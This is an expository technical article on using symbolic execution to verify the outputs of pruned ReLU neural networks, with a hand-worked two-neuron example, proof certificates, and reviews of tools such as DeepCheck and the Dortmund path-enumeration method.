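# Symbolic execution for verifying the outputs of pruned neural networks

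## What pruning changes and what a formal check of the outputs establishes

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons from a trained neural network, usually to make it small and fast enough for a phone, a sensor or a vehicle. The smaller network computes a somewhat different function from the original, so it can give outputs that the original never gave. Symbolic execution, a software engineering technique in use since the 1970s, runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values and so covers whole classes of inputs at once. Applied to a pruned network, it can prove that no input in a chosen region leads to a forbidden output, which testing cannot do.

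### The network and what pruning removes

In a feed-forward network, numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other end, with no loops on the way. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Mathematicians call this step an affine map. Between the affine maps sits an activation function, which in the networks discussed here is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), max(0, x). It passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network with two hidden layers, meaning layers between input and output, computes

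f(x) = W₃ · max(0, W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the matrices W hold the weights and the vectors b hold the biases. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. A neuron is one row of a hidden layer: it forms a weighted sum and applies ReLU to it. If the sum is positive the neuron is on, and otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is known, each max(0, ·) becomes either "keep" or "zero", and the whole formula shrinks to a single affine map.

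Weight pruning, also called unstructured pruning, sets individual entries of the weight matrices to zero. Node pruning, a form of structured pruning, deletes a neuron and all the weights leading into and out of it. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a network of 40 weights that has two inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons each and one output. Pruning 20% of the weights removes 8 and leaves 32. Pruning 20% of the neurons takes one from each hidden layer, which removes 12 weights and leaves 28.

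The most common rule is to delete by magnitude, starting with the weights closest to zero or, in node pruning, the neurons whose incoming weights have the smallest total size. This assumes that small weights matter little, which is often true on average, but the rule doesn't limit how much the output can change for a particular input. For example, if a weight of 0.01 is attached to a neuron whose output reaches 500, deleting the weight removes 5 from the next sum. Some deletions leave the function exactly as it was. If pruning has removed all of a neuron's incoming weights, the neuron outputs a constant, and Lastruccio and colleagues add that constant's contribution to the biases of the next layer before they delete the neuron.

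Engineers often finetune a network after pruning, training it further to recover lost accuracy. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle of pruning a little, retraining, and repeating. Methods of this type have removed 89% of the weights of ResNet56, an image classifier, on the standard image dataset CIFAR-10. Retraining very large models takes a lot of computation, and *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists several recent methods that prune them in one shot without retraining. After plain magnitude pruning without finetuning, every surviving weight keeps its old value, so the pruned and original networks differ only in the deleted parts. Finetuning can change all the surviving weights, which makes the networks' similarity harder to exploit in verification.

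### Why neither a test score nor an old proof is enough

The usual check on a pruned network is its test accuracy, the share of held-out examples it labels correctly. Two networks can have the same accuracy and still be wrong about different examples. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared the label that each group of 30 gave most often to each image. Removing 30% of the weights lowered mean accuracy from 76.68% to 76.46%, but it changed the most frequent label for 1,819 images, roughly 3.6% of the test set. Many of those images were hard or badly labelled, so not every change was an error.

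The same thing happens with text. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) found inputs on which pruned and unpruned language models disagreed in every setting they tried. In one example, a sentence about a woman painting a mural is paired with a sentence stating that a woman is painting. The unpruned model correctly labelled the pair an entailment, but the pruned model labelled it a contradiction.

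A coarse score can even improve while the pruned network gets worse. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studies detectors that sort network traffic into 34 classes of attack and normal use. At 80% sparsity (the share of weights removed), it reports material damage to 17 of the classes, and in one model the detection rate for one type of flooding attack fell from 0.68 to zero. Yet the pruned detector scored 0.972 at distinguishing attacks from normal traffic, compared with 0.969 for the original.

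The missing weights may not explain all of this. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) compared an image classifier of 94.53% accuracy with sparse versions of 94.39% and found different predictions on 4.8% of the test images. But those sparse networks had been reset to their initial weights and retrained, and retraining can change predictions even without pruning. Some evidence also favours pruning. For control policies in simulated walking robots, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) derives a guarantee against disturbed inputs that only improves as weights are removed, although it also finds that weaknesses to specific input patterns remain. Liebenwein and colleagues review earlier studies of deliberately disturbed inputs, some of which favour pruning and some of which do not.

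Even a perfect test score can't show that a network's outputs are correct throughout a region of inputs, because a test set is finite and a region usually is not. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that nobody can run a network on every point of a continuous space. A deliberate search for bad inputs does better than random testing, but a bad input may still exist even if the search finds none.

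A proof that the original network is safe doesn't by itself cover the pruned network, because pruning changes the weights. Extending the proof requires a bound on how much the two networks' outputs can differ anywhere in the input region. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows how to use such a bound for classifiers, going from the pruned network to the original, and the same arithmetic works in the other direction. If the original's score for the correct class always exceeds every other score by at least 0.5, and pruning changes no score by more than 0.2, the lead can shrink by at most 0.4 and the pruned network still gets the class right. If pruning can change a score by 0.3, the lead could shrink by 0.6, and the original proof no longer guarantees the right class. The bound must hold for every input in the region, so it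 needs its own proof.

An input that fools a pruned network does not necessarily fool the original. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, search for inputs that fool the original by using a pruned network, which takes less computation, but they must then test each candidate on the original.

### Symbolic execution of an ordinary program

Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, illustrate the technique with a program that amounts to three lines:

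```
y = x * 2
if y == 12:
    raise_alarm()
```

A tester who picks x at random from the 2³² values of a four-byte integer will hardly ever pick one that sets off the alarm. To check whether the alarm can go off, a symbolic execution engine gives x the symbolic value λ, which stands for any number, and goes through the program line by line. After the first line, it records that y equals 2λ. At the second line the program can go two ways, so the engine splits the run in two and records the condition 2λ = 12 for one branch and 2λ ≠ 12 for the other.

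This record of the choices along one route is called a path condition. The engine passes the path condition of the alarm branch to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or shows that none exist. Here the solver returns x = 6, a concrete input that triggers the alarm. If the branch contained a further test, such as "if x > 10", the path condition for passing both tests would be 2λ = 12 and λ > 10. No number satisfies both, so that path would be infeasible and the engine would drop it.

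If the engine explores every feasible path, it has accounted for every input. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) warn in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* that exploring every path rarely works beyond small programs, since each branch can double the number of paths.

Symbolic execution can be applied to a neural network because ReLU is a branch, an observation that *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) builds on. A network in its usual form contains no if-statements, but max(0, x) can be written as "if x > 0 return x, else return 0". A path through the resulting program is one combination of on and off states for all the neurons, and its path condition is a list of linear inequalities on the input. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls the number of paths too large for complete coverage, a problem discussed in a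 later section.

### The reachable output set and the specification

For an ordinary program the question was whether the alarm can go off. For a network, the corresponding question is about the set of all outputs it can produce. Given a network f and an input region X, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define the reachable output set as

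Reach(f, X) = {f(x) : x in X}.

Someone then has to write down which outputs are acceptable. The specification has the general form: for all x, pre(x) implies post(f(x)). The precondition "pre" defines the input region X, and the postcondition "post" defines the set Y of acceptable outputs. Verification checks whether Reach(f, X) lies inside Y. Solvers usually work on the negated question, which *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) states as whether there is an x for which pre(x) is true and post(f(x)) is false. Any such x is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the specification holds.

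The simplest kind of specification is an output range. For example, suppose a network turns sensor readings into a steering angle, and X contains all readings that can occur on a straight road at moderate speed. The specification might require the angle to stay between −5 and 5 degrees. Y is then that interval, and the verifier has to show that the smallest and largest reachable angles both lie within it.

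The other example is local robustness, which most studies of image classifiers use. For an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, X contains every image in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most a small amount ε. A classifier outputs one score per class and assigns the class with the highest score, so Y is the set of score vectors in which the correct class scores highest. If Reach(f, X) lies inside Y, no change within ε can alter the label. The result covers only this image and this ε, so a study that reports "verified" networks has normally repeated the check for many images.

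Finding Reach(f, X) exactly takes a lot of computation, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that is certain to contain it. Suppose the steering angle actually ranges from −3 to 4 degrees. If a method computes a range of −4 to 4.8, the specification holds, because that range contains every reachable output and lies within the limits. If a cruder method computes −6 to 7, it has to return "unknown", because the values outside the limits may come only from the approximation, as they do here. Running test inputs, by contrast, finds only some of the reachable outputs, so it can reveal a violation but never rule one out.

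A method is sound if it never reports that a specification is met when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the specification is met. Liu and colleagues survey only sound methods, some of which trade completeness for speed. Soundness is essential for a pruned network that will be used in a vehicle, because an unsound method may lead an engineer to approve a network that steers off the road. An incomplete method leaves some cases undecided.

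### Relatives of symbolic execution

Few published studies of pruned networks use symbolic execution in the strict sense, which analyzes a network path by path. Most use closely related methods that also reason over the on and off states of neurons.

Li and Li use constraint solving. They write the whole network as one set of formulas, in which each neuron either has a sum of at least zero and passes it through, or has a negative sum and outputs zero. The solver tries states neuron by neuron and can abandon a partial combination as soon as it finds a contradiction, without fixing the remaining neurons. Pham and colleagues use integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and the optimiser searches for the input that comes closest to breaking the specification, or breaks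 it by the most.

Set propagation looks less like symbolic execution, because it pushes the whole input region through the network one layer at a time. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) does this with a type of set that can represent the output of a ReLU network exactly. The set's description grows with the number of neurons, so the method first removes neurons and then adds the resulting error to the set, which ensures that it still contains the original network's outputs. Other versions of set propagation over-approximate the set at each layer. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) verifies that an input region is safe if the enclosing set contains no unsafe outputs.

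All of these methods benefit from neurons whose state never changes. If a neuron's weighted sum stays between 0.3 and 2 over the whole input region, the neuron is stable, meaning that it is always on and there is no branch to explore. If the sum can range from −1 to 2, the neuron is unstable, and the method must either treat the two states separately or approximate. Deleting a neuron removes its branch from the problem. Deleting a single weight does not remove the branch directly, but Lastruccio and colleagues show that it tends to narrow the computed range of the sums, sometimes enough to make an unstable neuron stable.

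## A two-neuron network checked by hand before and after pruning

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check completely by hand. The input x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and the input x₂ between −1 and 1, so the input region is a rectangle. The network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 0.2·x₂)

and the specification is −0.9 ≤ y ≤ 0.9. The original network meets it. Magnitude pruning then deletes the smallest weight, 0.2, and the same check turns up an input for which the pruned network outputs 1.

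### The network as a program

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, give rules for rewriting a ReLU network as a program with only two kinds of statement: assignments of weighted sums, and if-statements that test a linear inequality. For this network the result is five lines long:

```
h1 = x1 + x2
if h1 < 0: h1 = 0
h2 = x1 + 0.2*x2
if h2 < 0: h2 = 0
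y = h1 - h2
```

Here, a neuron counts as on when its sum is zero or more, as in Li and Li's formulas. Other work counts a sum of exactly zero as off. Vincent and Schwager (2022) point out in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that the choice doesn't affect the output, because a neuron whose sum is zero outputs zero either way.

The two if-statements split a symbolic run into four paths, each ending with a path condition and a formula for y. In *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, Bauer, Glock and Pinzger (2026) record the same pair for each path through a Java method and note that the path conditions of a deterministic program are mutually exclusive. Every input in the rectangle therefore follows exactly one of the four paths.

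### The four paths of the original network

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Path condition | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + 0.2·x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.8·x₂ | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ + 0.2·x₂ ≥ 0 | −x₁ − 0.2·x₂ | above −0.8, up to 0 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ + 0.2·x₂ < 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + 0.2·x₂ < 0 | none | infeasible |

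With both neurons on, x₁ cancels out and the output is x₂ − 0.2·x₂ = 0.8·x₂. It equals 0.8 wherever x₂ = 1 and −0.8 only at the corner (1, −1), since x₂ = −1 satisfies the path condition only if x₁ = 1.

The inputs that turn neuron 1 off and leave neuron 2 on form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.2, −1) and (1, −1). The formula −x₁ − 0.2·x₂ is linear, so its largest and smallest values on the triangle occur at the corners, where it equals 0, 0 and −0.8. The corner (1, −1) makes the first sum exactly zero and so belongs to the on/on path, which is why the table has "above −0.8" for the off/on path.

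No point in the input region follows the last path, although its two inequalities look compatible. Multiplying the first, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, by 0.2 gives 0.2·x₁ + 0.2·x₂ ≥ 0. Subtracting this from the second, x₁ + 0.2·x₂ < 0, leaves 0.8·x₁ < 0, which is impossible because x₁ is never negative there. The point (−0.5, 1) does turn neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, but it lies outside the region. Widening the region to include negative values of x₁ would make the path feasible, and it would then need its own check.

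The reachable output set is the union of the three remaining ranges, which is the interval from −0.8 to 0.8. It lies inside the limits of −0.9 and 0.9, so the specification holds for every input in the rectangle, with a margin of 0.1 on each side.

### The same check after deleting one weight

Without the weight 0.2, the network computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁). The second neuron now receives only x₁, which is never negative. The neuron is therefore always on, and symbolic execution no longer branches at its if-statement.

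| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Path condition | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ | −1 to 1 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ < 0 | −x₁ | above −1, up to 0 |

The reachable output set has grown to the interval from −1 to 1, and the specification fails. The input (0, 1) is a counterexample. The pruned network computes ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1 there, while the original computes ReLU(1) − ReLU(0.2) = 0.8.

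In the original network, the small weight made the second neuron cancel a fifth of x₂ whenever both neurons were active. Pruning that weight raises the slope from 0.8 to 1. This changes y by at most 0.2, but the original network satisfied the property by a margin of only 0.1.

Violations occur wherever x₂ is above 0.9, and in the small square where x₁ is above 0.9 and x₂ is below −0.9. Together these areas cover 5.5% of the rectangle. Random testing would probably soon find a violation, though twenty uniformly random test points would miss both areas about one time in three. In a network with hundreds of input variables, the violating share can be far smaller.

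### From paths to the reachable output set

The procedure for a larger ReLU network is the same:

1. Pick a combination of on and off states and write every neuron's sum as a formula in the inputs. This has to go layer by layer, because the formula for a later neuron depends on which earlier neurons are on.
2. Collect the inequalities that these states require and add the limits of the input region. Together they describe a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which contains exactly the inputs that follow the path. If it is empty, drop the path.
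3. Combine the layers into a single affine map Wx + b, which gives the network's output everywhere on that polytope.
4. Work out the set of outputs that the map produces from the polytope. The union of these sets over all feasible paths is the reachable output set.
5. Compare the reachable output set with the specification.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that every feasible path has such an affine map and writes the on and off states as a diagonal matrix D, with 1 for on and 0 for off. For one hidden layer the map is

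y = W₂·D·(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

In the original example, the rows of W₁ are (1, 1) and (1, 0.2), W₂ is (1, −1), and the biases are zero. On the off/on path, D keeps only the second neuron, so W₂·D·W₁ is −1 times the second row of W₁, or (−1, −0.2). These are the coefficients of the table's formula, −x₁ − 0.2·x₂. A deeper network has one D matrix for each hidden layer.

Step 4 was easy because y is a single number. For each path, we can find the range of y by solving two linear programs, one to maximise y and one to minimise it. (A linear program maximises or minimises a linear formula subject to linear inequalities.) With several outputs, the image of each polytope is another polytope. Vincent and Schwager compute it by substitution if W is invertible and by a more general projection method otherwise.

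Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) explain in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* that n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, though many are infeasible. For example, Vincent and Schwager built a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, which has 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 possible patterns, and found only 166 regions. Their method starts from the pattern of one concrete input and crosses the sides of each polytope into its neighbours, so it never has to try most of the infeasible patterns.

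*Neural Network Verification with DSE* (Böing, Howar and colleagues, 2022) lists the feasible paths first and checks the specification afterwards, so one list can serve several specifications. The tables above work the same way. If an engineer tightened the limits to −0.7 and 0.7, the first table would show that the original network fails, without a new search for paths. Pruning requires a new list because it changes the path conditions.

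### How a solver returns a counterexample or a proof

A verifier can skip step 4 and look directly for a violation. The specification −0.9 ≤ y ≤ 0.9 can fail in two ways, y > 0.9 or y < −0.9. For each path and each type of violation, the solver checks whether any input satisfies the path condition, the limits of the input region and the violating inequality together. A ten-class classifier would have nine types of violation, one for each wrong class that could outscore the correct one.

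The pruned network has two paths and therefore four of these problems. Three have solutions:

| Path | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| on/on | x₂ > 0.9 | counterexample (0, 1), y = 1 |
| on/on | x₂ < −0.9 | counterexample (1, −0.95), y = −0.95 |
| off/on | −x₁ > 0.9 | no solution, because x₁ ≥ 0 |
| off/on | −x₁ < −0.9 | counterexample (0.95, −1), y = −0.95 |

The solver can stop at the first solution. Anyone can confirm the result by running that input through the network, so Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, treat the counterexample itself as a proof.

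The original network has three feasible paths and six problems, and none of the problems has a solution. A user would have to trust the solver on this result. Isac and colleagues advise caution because verifiers are complex programs that may contain bugs, and because they normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. To address this, the solver can output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

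Take the least obvious of the six, a violation of the lower limit with neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on. The relevant inequalities are

x₁ + 0.2·x₂ > 0.9 (the output is below −0.9)
x₁ + x₂ < 0 (neuron 1 is off)
x₂ ≥ −1 (the limit of the input region)

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives −0.8·x₂ > 0.9. Adding 0.8 times the third cancels x₂ and leaves 0 > 0.1, which is false. The proof consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 0.8. A checker only has to confirm that none is negative, that the variables cancel and that the remaining statement is false. The proof needs the path condition because the limits of the rectangle alone would let x₁ + 0.2·x₂ rise to 1.2.

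Such a list of multipliers is called a Farkas certificate, and one exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Gokavarapu shows that a certificate never needs more than d + 1 inequalities, where d is the number of variables. A network with two inputs therefore needs at most three, which is the number used in the example. Gokavarapu's checker uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its result.

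A solver does not always need to finish every path. To check the upper limit for the original network, it can split on neuron 1 and leave neuron 2 undecided. ReLU never outputs less than its input, so the second neuron outputs at least x₁ + 0.2·x₂. With neuron 1 on, y is therefore at most 0.8·x₂, which is at most 0.8. With neuron 1 off, y is at most 0. Both cases rule out y > 0.9. For the lower limit, the same reasoning works if the solver splits on neuron 2 and leaves neuron 1 undecided. The best neuron to split on depends on the property being checked, and *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make that choice in larger networks.

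The complete proof is then a tree, with a split at each fork and a certificate at the end of each branch. In practice it also contains many intermediate bounds that the verifier derived, and it can become extremely large. Isac and colleagues removed the bounds that the final argument did not use, which reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark.

### Fewer paths do not mean safer outputs

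Pruning cut the number of feasible paths in the example from three to two. *Getting Away with More Network Pruning* (Cai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is common. A neuron with only a few parameters left is likely to become stable, because those parameters may all have the same sign. After the first layer, a neuron's inputs are ReLU outputs and never negative, so positive weights and a positive bias keep it active. If each parameter is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all of them share a sign is 1/512 for ten parameters and 1/4 for three.

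Cai and colleagues also counted the paths in trained networks. They took digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, removed the smallest weights and then finetuned them. On slices of the input space through a few sample images, the average number of regions fell as they removed more weights. Accuracy also fell at high levels of pruning.

Deleting a single weight can also add a path. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(0.9·x₁ + x₂), with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 0.8, so the neuron is always on. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.9, and leaves ReLU(x₂). Because x₂ can have either sign, the neuron becomes unstable and has two possible paths instead of one.

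Nor does the size of a deleted weight show whether the specification will survive. Here are three ways to prune the example network, each of which leaves two feasible paths:

| What pruning removes | Reachable output set | −0.9 ≤ y ≤ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.8 to 0.8 | holds |
| the weight 0.2 from x₂ to neuron 2 | −1 to 1 | fails |
| the weight 1 from x₂ to neuron 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | holds |
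| neuron 2 | 0 to 2 | fails |

Deleting a weight five times as large keeps the outputs well within the limits but makes the network unfit for its original purpose. At the input (0, 1), the output changes from 0.8 to −0.2. The specification allows this because it limits the size of y but does not require the pruned network to behave like the original.

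## Running a network as a program: DeepCheck and the Dortmund path enumeration

The two-neuron network had at most four paths. A trained network with 30 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰, about a billion, which is too many to list in a table. DeepCheck, a tool from 2018, avoids this problem by following only the path that a single image takes. In 2022 a group at TU Dortmund listed every feasible path of two small networks by discarding infeasible combinations early. A version of this search that works on sets has handled networks with 300 ReLUs. None of these experiments involved pruning, but the methods would need no changes for a pruned network, because it is still a ReLU network with some weights or neurons missing.

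### DeepCheck follows the path of one image

Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepCheck on a small classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by four layers of ten neurons each. The last layer gives a score for each digit. The network's accuracy is 92%.

DeepCheck translates each neuron into a loop that computes the weighted sum and an if-statement that applies ReLU:

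```
val = 0
for j in range(n):              # n values from the previous layer
    val = val + w[j][i] * s[j]
val = val + b[i]
if val > 0: out[i] = val
else:       out[i] = 0
```

Running this code for every neuron, layer by layer, gives the same scores as the network. DeepCheck then uses concolic execution, which combines concrete and symbolic execution. It runs the program on an actual image, follows the resulting branch at each if-statement, and adds the matching inequality to the path condition. The image determines the state of every neuron, so DeepCheck doesn't have to search over paths.

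Ordinary concolic tools are slow even on a single path, because the formula for a late neuron contains the formulas of the earlier ones, and a solver has to parse and simplify all of it even if only one pixel is symbolic. For each neuron, DeepCheck instead keeps an array of 784 coefficients, one per pixel. The array for an input pixel has a 1 in that pixel's position and zeros elsewhere. A neuron's array is the weighted sum of the arrays in the layer before it, or all zeros if the neuron is off. The arrays for the ten scores show exactly how much each score changes with each pixel, for all images that follow the same path. Together with a constant term, they form the affine map of that path.

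For example, at the input (0.5, −0.8) of the unpruned two-neuron network, neuron 1 is off, so its array becomes (0, 0). Subtracting neuron 2's array, (1, 0.2), from this gives (−1, −0.2), the same coefficients as in the earlier matrix calculation.

DeepCheck also uses the coefficients to rank pixels by their influence on the winning score. Gopinath and colleagues tried three rankings, and the most useful one for finding attacks was based on each coefficient multiplied by its pixel's value.

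### One-pixel attacks

To attack an image, DeepCheck makes one or two pixels symbolic and leaves the others at their actual values. It then uses the constraint solver Z3 to search for pixel values that keep every neuron in its original state, give some wrong digit the highest score and stay within the permitted range. With a single symbolic pixel x, every condition on a neuron has the form B + C·x > 0 or B + C·x ≤ 0. Each condition restricts x to one side of a point on the number line, so Z3 only has to check whether any value of x satisfies them all.

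Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ten training images, one per digit. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the label on its own, and there were 126 such pixels among the 7,840 checked. The image of a 7 had 47 of them, while the images of a 2, a 3 and a 6 had one each. The network read the 3 as an 8 when its vulnerable pixel was turned black. A scan from the top left corner reaches that pixel on the 346th attempt. Trying pixels in order of influence reaches it on the 21st, which is the most attempts that any image needed with that ranking.

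An image has roughly 307,000 pairs of pixels, too many to check, so for two-pixel attacks DeepCheck tested only the 741 pairs formed by the 39 highest-ranked pixels. It found attacks on all ten images. For the image of a 3, 93 pairs allowed an attack, and in 55 of those neither pixel was enough alone.

A later paper by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, extends DeepCheck to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The symbolic values are the numbers that represent a word. The solver's answer rarely matches a real word, so the tool substitutes the nearest word in the vocabulary. This substitution may move the input onto another path, where the solver's formulas no longer apply, so the tool must run the network again to check whether the attack still works. In one negative review,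 replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" changed the label to positive.

Others have extended the approach. Schlüter and Nolte describe NEUROSPF, which translates networks into Java so that existing program analyzers can run on them. A later section covers concolic testing of transformers, the type of network behind language models.

### Why one path cannot prove that failures are absent

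The constraints force every neuron to keep its original state, so if the solver finds no attack, it has ruled out only attacks that stay on the original path. The later DeepCheck paper nevertheless treats this result as a proof that the network is robust to changes in the chosen pixels.

The pruned two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁), illustrates the gap. Its specification is still −0.9 ≤ y ≤ 0.9. At the input (0.3, −0.5), neuron 1 is off and the output is −0.3. Suppose we keep x₁ at 0.3, make x₂ symbolic and look for a violation on this path. The path condition requires x₂ to be below −0.3, where the output is always −0.3, so the solver finds no violation. Yet raising x₂ to 1 turns neuron 1 on and gives an output of 1, which breaks the specification. A proof would have to cover every path that a change in x₂ can lead to.

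*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes a method that could do this for changes to two inputs. The method takes a flat, two-dimensional slice of the input space and computes all the regions in it, each with its affine map. In the paper's small example, a network with four ReLUs has 16 on/off combinations, but the chosen slice contains only six regions, because one neuron is off throughout the slice and only the other three divide it. All the changes an attacker could make to two given pixels of an image form such a slice, so the method could determine whether changing those two pixels permits an attack on any path. Covering every pair would take about 307,000 runs per image.

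DeepCheck could still be useful after pruning, particularly for inputs whose label has changed. Running it on both networks would show which input variables gained or lost influence. For example, at the input (0.1, 1), both neurons are on in both versions of the example network. The coefficients are (0, 0.8) before pruning and (0, 1) after, so the rise in the output from 0.8 to 1 comes entirely from x₂. This comparison explains a known failure, but a guarantee for the whole input region requires analysing all the feasible paths.

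### The Dortmund experiment lists every feasible path

Böing and colleagues build the full list one layer at a time:

1. For the first hidden layer, keep each combination of on and off states that some input can produce.
2. Extend each surviving combination with every combination for the next layer, and ask the solver whether any input satisfies all the inequalities so far.
3. Drop the extensions that no input satisfies, and continue until the last layer.
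4. For each complete path, ask the solver whether an input can follow it and violate the property. If the answer is no for every path, the property holds.

The saving comes from step 3. If the inequalities for the first layers contradict each other, adding more can't make them satisfiable, so every combination that begins with the same states is infeasible too. Böing and colleagues give the example of two neurons that receive the same single input with weights w and −w, so their sums can never both be positive. If a network with 19 ReLUs contained such a pair in its first layer, ruling out "both on" would eliminate 2¹⁷ (131,072) of its 524,288 combinations before the solver processed any later layer.

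They timed the method on two networks, using a server with 72 processors:

| Network | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ReLUs | try all 524,288 combinations | unfinished after 5 days |
| 19 ReLUs | list feasible paths layer by layer | 5 hours |
| 19 ReLUs | the same, in parallel | 50 minutes |
| 38 ReLUs | list feasible paths layer by layer, in parallel | 15 hours |
| 38 ReLUs | check one property on the listed paths | 5 min 25 s |
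| 38 ReLUs | check the property on the whole network with MathSAT | 43 minutes |
| 38 ReLUs | check the property on the whole network with Z3 | 5.9 days |

MathSAT, like Z3, is a general constraint solver, but it is optimised for linear arithmetic. In the last two rows, each solver received the whole problem as one formula and had to handle the infeasible combinations itself.

Böing and colleagues report that about 1% of all combinations were feasible in their tests, which would be some 5,200 paths for the smaller network. The figure can hardly apply to the larger network, where 1% of the 2³⁸ combinations is 2.7 billion. The server would have had to check more than 8 million paths a second to finish in 5 minutes and 25 seconds. The feasible share probably falls steeply as networks grow, which helps this method, although the number of feasible paths still rises.

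Whether the list is worth computing depends on how many properties an engineer wants to check. For a single property, MathSAT needs 43 minutes and the Dortmund method more than 15 hours. Once the list exists, each property takes 5.4 minutes, about 37.6 fewer than with MathSAT. The Dortmund method therefore makes up the 900 minutes spent on the list after about 24 properties (900 / 37.6), if the others take as long as the one in the experiment. It is faster than Z3 even for one property. The comparison with MathSAT may be too generous to the Dortmund method, because the listing ran in parallel on many processors and a solver working on one formula often uses only one. On the other hand, Böing and colleagues call their implementation very unoptimised.

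With pruning, the break-even point applies to each version of the network separately. Suppose an engineer prunes the 38-ReLU network to five different levels and wants to check ten properties on each. If the times stayed the same, the Dortmund method would take about 80 hours and MathSAT about 36. Building the list makes more sense for a final pruned network that has to meet a long specification than for comparing many candidates. Pruning could also change the times, and a later section covers experiments that measured this for other verifiers.

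Rangaya, Sng and Trinh (2024), in *Effective Search Space Pruning for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, try to reduce the search further. (The pruning in their title removes branches of the search, not network weights.) When a path turns out to be infeasible, they extract an unsatisfiable core, a subset of its conditions that contradict each other. Any other path with the same core is also infeasible. In the original two-neuron network, "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off" is such a core. If the network had more layers, a solver could skip every path containing that combination.

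### Paths arranged as a decision tree

The list of paths can also take the form of a tree, which Schlüter and Nolte call a Typed Affine Decision Structure, or TADS. Each fork tests a linear inequality on the input, and each leaf holds an affine map. ("Typed" refers to the fixed numbers of inputs and outputs.) To compute an output, we start at the root, follow the answers to the tests and apply the map at the leaf. The trees for the two-neuron network over its input region are:

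```
original network                   pruned network

x1 + x2 >= 0?                      x1 + x2 >= 0?
  yes: y = 0.8*x2                    yes: y = x2
  no:  x1 + 0.2*x2 >= 0?             no:  y = -x1
         yes: y = -x1 - 0.2*x2
         no:  y = 0
```

Symbolic execution produces the tree by treating each neuron as a fork. Between forks it only has to combine affine maps, so the formula on each path stays compact however deep the network is. In ordinary programs, by contrast, variables can end up with expressions that don't simplify.

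The tree T is provably exact, meaning that N(x) = T(x) for every input x to the network N. A specification therefore holds for the network if it holds at every leaf for the inputs that satisfy that leaf's path condition. Many methods for explaining networks instead replace the network with a simpler model that only resembles it near a given input.

Schlüter and Nolte work through a network with two inputs, a and b, and hidden layers of four and three neurons. The seven ReLUs allow 128 combinations of active and inactive states, but the tree has only 13 leaves after infeasible paths are removed. Much of the reduction happens in the first layer. Its four sums are a + 2b, a − 2b and their negatives, so the states of the first two neurons determine those of the other two, except when a sum is exactly zero. The input a = 0, b = 4 leads to a leaf with the map 8b − 34, which gives −2, the same output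 as the network.

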